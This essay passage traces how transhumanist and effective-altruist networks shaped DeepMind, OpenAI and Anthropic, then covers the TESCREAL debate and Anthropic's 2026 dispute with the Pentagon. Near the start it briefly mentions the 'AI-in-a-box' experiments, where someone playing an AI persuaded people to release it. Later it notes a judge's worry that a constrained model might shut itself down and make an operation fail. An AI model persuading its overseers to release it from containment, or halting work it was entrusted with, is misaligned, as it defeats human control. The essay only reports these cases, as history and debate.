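Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a guide for beginners, quotes similar worries from Bill Gates, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and mentions that Musk gave $10 million to study the danger.

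Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, was another. In early 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject and cited the "AI-in-a-box" experiments, in which Yudkowsky had played an AI and talked people into releasing it.

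Altman also suggested estimating the arrival date much as Bostrom and Hans Moravec had in the 1990s. He started from 100 trillion connections between neurons, with each neuron firing five times a second. This comes to 5 × 10¹⁴ signals a second, which is between Moravec's and Bostrom's figures for the brain.

At the end Altman, who co-founded OpenAI about nine months later, thanked the people who had read his drafts. They included Karnofsky; Luke Muehlhauser, who was then finishing his time as head of MIRI, the former Singularity Institute; and "especially" Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic.

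### How Musk and Altman came to start OpenAI

Hassabis gave Musk the idea that alarmed him in about 2012, before Bostrom's book came out. The book may have strengthened his alarm, but a quarrel with Larry Page influenced what Musk did next at least as much as the book did.

Metz and colleagues describe the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley in July 2015. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines and that the best of many competing kinds of intelligence would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life.

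Page sounded much more like an Extropian than Musk did, and Moravec had told the Extropians much the same thing as Page in 1994. Musk's fear came from people in or near the same movement, and he was using it to argue against one of its oldest hopes.

Google's purchase had also left Musk with no stake in DeepMind. A few weeks after the party he had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and they started OpenAI later that year.

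OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. It named nine donors, including Musk, Altman, Thiel and Amazon's cloud computing business, who had together committed $1 billion. The founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years (OpenAI, 2015). They did not say how much each donor had promised, so Thiel's share could have been large or small. He was also a part-time partner at Y Combinator that year, and may have joined as much because he was Altman's colleague as because he wanted to fund AI safety.

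In the announcement, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote mostly about *deep learning*, in which a program with many layers of simple units learns from data instead of following a programmer's rules. They said human-level AI could damage society if people built or used it incorrectly, but mentioned neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky. The Future of Life Institute (2015), a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, posted the same text that day.

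Altman told a reporter, in remarks that Fortune (2025) reprinted, that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014". He said people were afraid to talk to him, and that he had to pursue Sutskever to get him to join. Two years earlier, Thiel had found DeepMind too mainstream. They may both be right, since companies could be paying heavily for image-recognition programs while a researcher still risked ridicule for admitting that the aim was AGI.

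In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been "critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reprinted the message and interpreted it as a reply to Yudkowsky's attacks on people like Altman. Altman may have exaggerated to annoy Yudkowsky. Other sources confirm that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded. The claim about OpenAI depends on Altman's word, but his posts from 2015 support it, since they predate the quarrel and show whose arguments he had been reading.

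### The call of May 2011

Amodei had met these arguments years earlier. In February 2011 the Singularity Institute told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that its two biggest endorsers were probably Thiel and Tallinn. It said Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had found none. GiveWell's interviewer had not known about Tallinn, and said talking to him might change their mind.

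Karnofsky spoke to Tallinn by phone on 10 May, and Amodei joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited the transcript together. Tallinn put the chance of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who has to look for a cure even if it may be too early to find one, and the institute's work to defusing a bomb.

Amodei doubted the comparison. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look so different from what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off. He found the institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that they most likely would not apply to what actually happened. Tallinn answered that intelligence had already transformed the planet once, so people should do everything they could.

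High stakes don't settle this disagreement. If a piece of research is equally likely to raise or lower the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, on average it saves nobody, however many lives are at stake. Tallinn needed a reason to think that the institute's work was more likely to help than to harm. He vouched for its staff as intelligent and immersed in the problem, but that was only a weak reason.

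Amodei also suggested that Google or Facebook might have insights in the next few years that would change everyone's view of intelligent systems. Tallinn doubted that such companies would, except perhaps Google, and said he would look to neuroscientists and AGI start-ups. Both were partly right, since Google bought DeepMind, an AGI start-up run by a neuroscientist.

Karnofsky and Tallinn kept arguing by email. Karnofsky described a program that would only print predictions, an early version of the "tool" in his 2012 critique. Tallinn thought it would be easy to turn such a program into something worse. A short second program could repeatedly query the first for which messages to send over the internet to reach a goal, then send them, and the two together would be an agent. Karnofsky replied that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Companies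 have since built both self-driving cars and AI agents because customers wanted them.

Karnofsky also doubted that a program could learn general intelligence by trial and error, since it would seem to need a perfect simulation of the world to practise in. He pointed out that the best chess programs used methods that people had devised. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself to play chess better than any human, starting from only the rules. But a chessboard is easy to simulate, as Karnofsky had acknowledged. The language models that Amodei later worked on got most of their general knowledge from text written by people, a possibility neither man raised in these exchanges.

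The transcript shows that Amodei knew the institute's arguments ten years before he co-founded Anthropic. But he was sceptical of them, so it is poor evidence that he simply adopted the institute's beliefs. He stayed in touch with people who discussed such questions. GiveWell (2012) lists him as a participant in a group conversation in December 2012 with Paul Christiano, who later worked with him on AI safety at OpenAI.

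### Effective altruism and the founding of Anthropic

*Gods and Demons* (2025), a critical chapter in Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, explains how effective altruists compare ways of doing good by *expected value*, the probability of a result multiplied by how good or bad it would be.

In a 2013 paper the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, used this method to compare working for a charity with getting rich and donating. He assumed that a rich donor could pay for two workers at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one the donor would have joined, and that half of the good the donor would have done as a charity worker would have happened anyway. These assumptions give donating an advantage of 40 to one (two times ten, doubled). Hao calls the numbers arbitrary. If half of what the donor paid for would also have happened anyway, for instance, the advantage would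 fall to 20 to one.

The same method makes existential risks look important, because even a small chance of losing the whole future is an enormous expected loss. Effective altruists ranked rogue AI among these risks. Alton's *The end is nigh* describes Yudkowsky as a key thinker behind effective altruism and its founders. Through the movement, people could work on the risk from AI without joining Yudkowsky's institute or caring about cryonics.

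In 2011 GiveWell, which Karnofsky had co-founded, formed a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The partnership became Open Philanthropy. In 2017, five years after Karnofsky had advised against donating to the Singularity Institute, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and he joined OpenAI's board. He later married Daniela Amodei, who worked at OpenAI, as did her brother Dario.

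Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. He was unhappy about Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019, which he thought was making OpenAI too commercial. According to five people who spoke to Metz and colleagues, he and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman. They failed and left, and about 15 of them started Anthropic in 2021. Hao puts more weight on Amodei's distrust of Altman, who Amodei thought was misleading in ways that could endanger humanity.

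That May, just over ten years after Tallinn's call with Karnofsky and Amodei, Anthropic announced that Tallinn had led its first funding round, of $124 million. Moskovitz also invested. The following year Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist whom a jury later convicted of fraud, invested about $500 million through his companies. In 2023 Amazon and Google together promised Anthropic $6 billion, nearly ten times the total of those two sums.

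The next table grades each company's ties to the network of the Singularity Institute and its supporters.

| Company | People | Money | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Strong: Legg came from these circles and Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel | Strong at the start: £1.4 million from Thiel and his firm | Strong: Legg thought AI was the century's greatest risk |
| OpenAI | Moderate: Altman took comments from MIRI's director | Unclear: Thiel was one of nine donors | Strong: Altman and Musk both recommended Bostrom's book |
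| Anthropic | Strong, but mostly through effective altruism | Strong at the start: Tallinn led the first round | Moderate: Amodei shared the concern but had doubted the institute's approach |

### Whether such companies would have appeared anyway

A lot of this history can be explained without the transhumanists. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two students trained a neural network that recognised objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered them $12 million to come to Beijing. They held an auction instead, with Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind as bidders. DeepMind soon dropped out. Hinton's team stopped the bidding at $44 million, while it was still rising, because they wanted to work for Google.

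Baidu, Google and Microsoft recognized the value of neural networks without Yudkowsky's help. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, in 2017. Amodei worked at both Baidu and Google before he joined OpenAI. Even without the Singularity Summits, computers would have become cheaper and these companies would have competed for researchers.

But this account does not explain why DeepMind started in 2010, when few investors cared about AI. It does suggest a limit to Thiel's influence. After Hinton's auction, a team as good as DeepMind's could probably have raised money from somebody else, so Thiel's investment may only have let the company start two or three years earlier. Without his money, though, the founders might have given up and taken other jobs. The extra years also mattered because they gave DeepMind time to build the Atari program that attracted Page.

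Small changes early on could also have affected which companies were founded later. Musk started OpenAI partly because Google had bought DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Without DeepMind, Google would still have had Hinton's team and the transformer, but Musk might have had no reason to fund a rival. Google had language models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but hurried to release its own chatbot afterwards. So the network probably made AI arrive somewhat sooner, although by then Yudkowsky wanted it to arrive later.

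The network's effect on the companies' stated concern with safety is easier to see. A laboratory that grew out of a search engine or an advertising business would have had little reason to demand an ethics board in 2014 or to tell job applicants that its product might kill everyone. Researchers could become worried without help from transhumanists, as Hinton did, but he did not leave Google and start warning the public until 2023, whereas Legg had been worried since at least 2011.

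It is harder to say whether the concern made anyone safer. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction in building a technology while trying to reduce its dangers. DeepMind's founders thought their understanding of the risks made them especially fit to build AGI. Musk didn't trust Page with it, and Amodei didn't trust Altman. Ralph Merkle had reasoned similarly when he opposed a ban on nanotechnology. But at most one company can be the most careful, and each new one gave the others another competitor. Legg had foreseen part of this in 2011, when he said that too few people were aware of the danger, but that an arms race might result if large companies and governments began to panic in secret.

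The transhumanist network had much less effect on how the technology worked or on who paid for it once it became expensive. Yudkowsky had expected programmers to write a seed AI that understood its own code. The three companies instead trained large neural networks that even their builders could not fully explain. Microsoft, Google and Amazon paid for most of the computers.

### What remained of longer lives and molecular machines

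OpenAI's announcement mentions neither ageing nor nanotechnology. But on his blog that year, Altman listed two ways superhuman AI might go well, one of which was that it could help us upload ourselves and "live forever in computers". He also suggested that the best long-term arrangement might be some kind of merger between humans and machines, which is close to what Page told Musk at the party. He later told a reporter that he had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company trying to add ten years to healthy life. This is more than fifty times Thiel's full pledge to Aubrey de Grey.

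Amodei did not found Anthropic as a longevity company either, but he discussed life extension in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that AI might produce a century of biological progress in a decade or less, and that doubling the human lifespan was possible. The Extropians had wanted a superintelligence largely because it might cure ageing before they died, while Amodei presented the cure as one of several benefits, along with less poverty and better treatment of mental illness.

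Molecular manufacturing fared worst, and none of the three companies set out to build an assembler. DeepMind did work on a problem close to the one Drexler had started with. In 2020 its program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements, which nobody could do when Drexler wrote *Engines of Creation*. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. The other half went to David Baker, a biochemist in Seattle who designs new proteins, which was the first step in Drexler's 1981 proposal. The Foresight Institute had given Baker a prize for such work twenty years earlier.

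## 2022 to 2026: the dispute over what AI companies inherited, and their defence work

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many people who had never heard of the Extropians began to wonder why AI executives talked so much about utopia and extinction. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres thought both themes came from the same family of ideas. They called it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

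*Singularitarians* expect the Singularity and want to help bring it about. *Cosmism* here mostly means Ben Goertzel's hope that people will merge with machines and spread through the universe. *Rationalists* belong to the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's site LessWrong. *Longtermists* think our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics, because most people who will ever live may not have been born yet.

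Torres told Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, about first coming across transhumanism in the mid-2000s and soon publishing a paper against it. Torres later became a longtermist, then decided that longtermism was dangerous.

### What Gebru and Torres claim

Torres set out the argument in 2023 in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and published a full paper with Gebru the following year. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profits, but argues that the ideologies are just as important in explaining why companies are trying to build AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, adds that the values behind much of this effort are rooted in the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which aimed to improve the human species by controlling who had children.

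The evidence includes shared money, ideas and people, and the shared people are easy to document. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, for example, both posted to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, and Bostrom later wrote some of the founding papers of longtermism.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, Jaiswal (2025) names Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman, Moskovitz and three others as the bundle's rich supporters and says they have contributed tens of billions of dollars to it. That is over a thousand times what Aubrey de Grey put into SENS, so the total presumably includes investments in AI companies, which are weaker evidence of belief than gifts are.

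The shared idea is that advanced technology will either give us paradise or kill us. In Torres's account, AGI replaces God and cryonics replaces resurrection. James Hughes had made a similar comparison two decades earlier when he called the Singularity a "techno-Rapture". Torres also points out that Altman signed up with Nectome, a company that hoped to preserve people's brains for later uploading.

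Gebru and Torres have another objection to AGI, which doesn't depend on anyone's intellectual ancestry. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays on X-rays that doctors have already diagnosed. Nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine that is meant to do everything, so nobody can show that it is safe. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with narrow, well-defined purposes. Yudkowsky would agree with much of this, although he worries about the machine's goals and they worry more about harm to workers, users and the environment.

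### The evidence about eugenics

Julian Huxley, who proposed the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Globaia says in a guide to the paper that he developed transhumanism while in that post. The dates don't quite fit, because his essay came out in 1957, but he had been active in the society for decades.

More recent evidence comes from the movement's own writing. In 1996 Bostrom sent a message to the Extropians' mailing list that used a racist slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised in January 2023 and repudiated the message. Torres objects that he apologised for the slur without withdrawing the claim. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom also listed among the risks to humanity's future the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective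 altruist, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a scheme for scoring people that took away points for an IQ of 100.

Critics of the label reply that it is unfair to judge people by the views of their intellectual predecessors. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher developed much of modern statistics, and all three were eugenicists. A hospital that calculates a correlation isn't practising eugenics, because using the method doesn't require sharing its inventors' aims. They argue that Huxley's presidency is similarly poor evidence of what a programmer at OpenAI wants.

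The later examples deserve more weight because they come from people who shaped these groups. But they are a few documents picked from decades of writing by thousands of people. To find out whether such attitudes are "widespread", as Gebru's institute says, someone would have to survey AI researchers and compare them with, say, surgeons or bankers of the same age and education.

The two sides also disagree about what was wrong with eugenics. Governments sterilised people against their will, whereas most transhumanists want people to choose enhancements for themselves and their children. Some philosophers who favour such choices openly call them "liberal eugenics". A critic can answer that if rich parents all freely select for the same traits, everyone else will be under pressure to follow.

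### Whether the label joins people who disagree

Torres places people with opposing views on AI in the same TESCREAL bundle. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who once called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile, believes that slowing AI development will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, while Yudkowsky believes that continuing it will kill everyone.

The writer Ozy Brennan defends part of this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan imagines explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in voting and in the right to criticise rulers. Andreessen and Yudkowsky likewise assume that machines can think, that the future will soon become very strange and that our descendants should spread to the stars. Outsiders who don't know about these shared assumptions will find the argument between the two men hard to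 follow.

Brennan objects that Torres moves from saying that people share some assumptions to treating them as believers in one dangerous ideology. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Torres's definitions make this problem worse. The Truthdig essay first describes a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. The second definition covers almost any transhumanist who expects a Singularity and almost any longtermist who donates through effective altruism.

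The label is therefore useful for predicting that someone thinks AI matters enormously, but little use for predicting whether they want to speed it up or stop it.

Torres's most serious charge is that longtermists could justify almost anything, since the future might contain 10⁵⁸ digital people and no present harm could outweigh that. Brennan replies that longtermists treat such conclusions as paradoxes to avoid, and that their real disagreement with Torres is about facts. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the risk of existential catastrophe at about one in 1,000 from climate change and one in ten from AI. Someone with the same ethics who put the risk from AI at one in 10,000 would worry more about climate change than about AI.

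I think Brennan is mostly right, but the ethics do matter in some cases. Suppose one project would certainly save 100,000 people, while another would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the second would save 8,000 of them on average, so anyone who counts only living people should choose the first. But given the same facts, someone who also counts a trillion future people would expect the second to save about a million more, and would choose that one.

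Brennan also points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, which somebody would have to enforce. Torres had criticised Yudkowsky for arguing in *TIME* that countries should be willing to bomb an illegal data centre even at some risk of nuclear war. Enforcing any ban that covers nuclear powers raises the same difficulty, whatever the reasons for the ban.

### The left-wing reply

Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscientist, answered Gebru and Torres in an article called "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They agreed with some of the criticism, especially of the billionaires, but argued that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing which Gebru and Torres ignored, and that rejecting all of them would leave the left with nothing to say about new technology. Hughes and Sennesh were still making this case in November 2025, on the podcast Bungacast.

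The surveys in section one support Hughes's account of the membership, since left-wingers were the largest political bloc in the World Transhumanist Association in 2003 and 2005. But the surveys don't test the claim about power, because one libertarian who funds a company matters more to its history than a thousand social democrats who pay membership dues. Hughes now hosts a podcast for the Technoprogressive Hub, which campaigns for a "high-tech and radically democratic future", but he has not found a patron as rich as Thiel.

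Some critics attack transhumanist politics without using the acronym. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes "up wing" thinkers, who treat technology as a way to escape political and ethical disputes. The description is close to one Dale Carrico gave in 2007, and it fits some of these thinkers very well. It clearly doesn't fit Hughes, who wants voters to settle those disputes.

### Adam Becker's objection

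Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, published *More Everything Forever* in 2025. He covers many of the same people as Torres, but spends more of the book on whether their predictions could come true. He argues, for example, that Mars would make a terrible refuge because of its radiation, thin air and poisonous soil, and that Earth would be easier to live on even after an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

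Becker also objects to the assumption that growth can continue indefinitely. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. If that rate grew by 2 per cent a year, it would double every 35 years, and in a little over 1,500 years (about 44 doublings) we would need the Sun's entire output. His objection revives the argument over *The Limits to Growth* that led to the founding of the L5 Society, except that Becker's limits apply to space colonies too.

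That is a good reply to anyone who says growth can last forever, but a much weaker one to people who expect great changes this century, because growth could continue for centuries before reaching such a limit. AI has also improved enormously since Becker wrote the book, while conditions on Mars have not changed, so his doubts about superintelligence need more defence than his doubts about Mars.

### Where the old allies stand now

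In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put public communication and policy ahead of technical research. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that companies train modern AI systems rather than designing them part by part, so nobody can choose a system's goals with any confidence. They want an international treaty to halt work on superintelligence. Inspectors would monitor large collections of AI chips, and countries would have to be willing to use force against anyone who broke the rules.

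Ralph Merkle argued in 2000 that a ban on nanotechnology would stop only responsible people. A ban on superintelligence would be easier to enforce in one way, because only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally good systems with less computing. If a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today and the number needed falls by two-thirds every year, about 410 chips would be enough after five years. A treaty would have to limit research as well as chips, because otherwise inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller data centres.

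Peter Thiel, who paid for much of MIRI's early work, now attacks people who want to slow technology down. He gave a series of lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025. According to recordings that reached the press, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. He worries that fear of catastrophe will lead people to accept a world government they can never get rid of.

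Thiel still holds the older transhumanist hopes. In June 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. He hesitated, said the question contained many others, and then answered yes. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) argues that transhumanists like Thiel want a new species to take over the world. Thiel did not go that far in the interview. He said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, but when uploading came up he said, "I'd rather have my body".

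Thiel and Torres agree about uploading, at least. Torres argues that someone could copy an uploaded mind and keep one copy in France and another in China. If both copies were the original person and one died, that person would be both alive and dead, so Torres concludes that neither copy is that person. A transhumanist could answer that people don't need to be strictly identical to a copy to care about its survival, if it has their memories and plans.

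Other people in AI would be content to see machines replace us. Torres describes a symposium called "Worthy Successor", which an AI market researcher held in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025. Hans Moravec had expressed a similar view to the Extropians in 1994. The old network now includes people who want to stop superintelligence, people who want to speed it up and people who hope it will take humanity's place.

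Oxford's philosophy faculty closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. It had stopped the institute from hiring or raising money in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The row over Bostrom's old email came more than two years after the freeze, so it can't have caused it, though it probably didn't help the institute.

The Foresight Institute has survived by broadening its interests. It still holds meetings on molecular machines, and it gives grants for AI safety, including work on computer security and on how multiple AI systems might interact safely. Its other programmes cover longevity, brain technology and space. It has kept closer to the old combination of interests than any other group from the 1980s and 1990s.

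### What the Pentagon buys

In the same years, the AI companies began to sell to the armed forces. OpenAI removed its blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. In February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote the post explaining the change. In 2014 he and the other founders had made Google agree to keep DeepMind's technology from military use.

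In July 2025 the Pentagon's central AI office announced awards to four companies for work on national security (CDAO, 2025). One was a contract OpenAI had won the month before (Breaking Defense, 2025). Palantir already had a larger contract for its Maven system, and reached a far larger agreement with the Army that summer.

| Company | What the military is buying | Maximum value | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
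| Palantir | Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and helps choose targets | $480 million, later about $1.3 billion | May 2024; raised May 2025 |
| OpenAI | Advanced AI for national security | $200 million | June 2025 |
| Anthropic, Google and xAI | Advanced AI for national security | $200 million each | July 2025 |
| Palantir | Software for the whole US Army | $10 billion over ten years | Summer 2025 |

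These amounts are ceilings, so the companies may receive much less. Even the full $200 million would have been a thirtieth of what Amazon and Google promised Anthropic in 2023. The AI companies could have done without the money, although working with the Pentagon might lead to larger contracts later.

Anthropic had already reached classified users through Palantir, which agreed in November 2024 to offer Anthropic's model, Claude, to defence and intelligence agencies. During the American campaign in Iran in 2026, Claude was part of Maven. According to Capital Brief, the system used large amounts of classified data to suggest targets and rank them in real time.

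### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

By February 2026 the Pentagon wanted all four companies to let it use their AI for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. It did not want Claude to control autonomous weapons, because it thought AI was not yet reliable enough. It also did not want Claude used for mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of fundamental rights.

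At the end of the month President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told military contractors to end all business with the company and wrote that soldiers would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) adds that he allowed six months to switch to another supplier. On 5 March the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Toropin (2026) called unprecedented.

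Officials were treating Anthropic as a danger to the armed forces while the armed forces still depended on Claude. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that it would take more than a month even to begin replacing Claude in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and so far it has won one case and lost the other. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products. But Popular AI (2026) emphasises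 in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that Lin left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else.

A month later the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product or steal data, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

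Katsas's worry is reasonable, but the Pentagon had other ways to deal with it. In June a presidential memo barred suppliers from disabling or changing a model without the government's approval if soldiers depend on it. Such a rule addresses the danger of a sudden shutdown without harming the company's other business. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost sales, at least ten times the maximum value of its contract.

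On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The Pentagon's chief technology officer had said in September that about 90 per cent of its classified AI work had already moved to other systems, so Anthropic could lose the Pentagon as a customer even if it won in court.

### Whether the 2000s network led to the contracts

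Two donors to the Singularity Institute, Thiel and Tallinn, had ties to the companies behind the Maven targeting system. Thiel had co-founded Palantir, which built Maven, and Tallinn led the first investment in Anthropic, which supplied the model used in Maven.

Each part of that line is true, but the partnership between Palantir and Anthropic can be explained without the institute. Palantir had classified customers who wanted a language model, and Anthropic had one of the best. Nobody seems to have found evidence of a letter or meeting in which the institute or its donors brought the two companies together. The partnership also included Amazon, which had no part in the old network and would gain from selling the computing power.

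All four companies in the 2025 awards have some tie to that network, since Google owns DeepMind and Elon Musk founded xAI. But the Pentagon would have chosen much the same four if it had ignored those ties and picked the American companies with the best models. The main rival was Meta, which let anyone download its models and had already opened them to military users. In 2022 the Pentagon split a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which did not need introductions from transhumanists to win it.

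The military's interest in AI also predates the transhumanist network. DARPA was spending heavily on machine intelligence in the 1980s, before the Extropians existed. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts had more drone video than they could watch, and Google worked on an early version. The Pentagon's reason was an ordinary one, much like DARPA's reasons for wanting soldiers who needed less sleep.

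Personal ties matter in explaining how Silicon Valley and the Pentagon came together, but the easiest to document run through Palantir. Its current and former staff are a better place to start looking than the Extropians' mailing list. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise it. One was Palantir's chief technology officer, another was OpenAI's chief product officer, and a third, Bob McGrew, had worked at both companies. Palantir veterans also helped found Anduril, a weapons company that later partnered with OpenAI on defence against drones.

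Anthropic, which has strong ties to effective altruism, was the only one of the four companies to resist the Pentagon's terms, and its refusal may reflect ideas from the old network. However, neither of its reasons concerned superintelligence, and both could be argued on civil liberties grounds. There was also a precedent from before Anthropic existed. Thousands of Google employees protested against Maven in 2018, and Google let that contract lapse. One refusal among four companies is too little evidence to tell whether Anthropic's executives acted on the network's ideas or would have refused without them.
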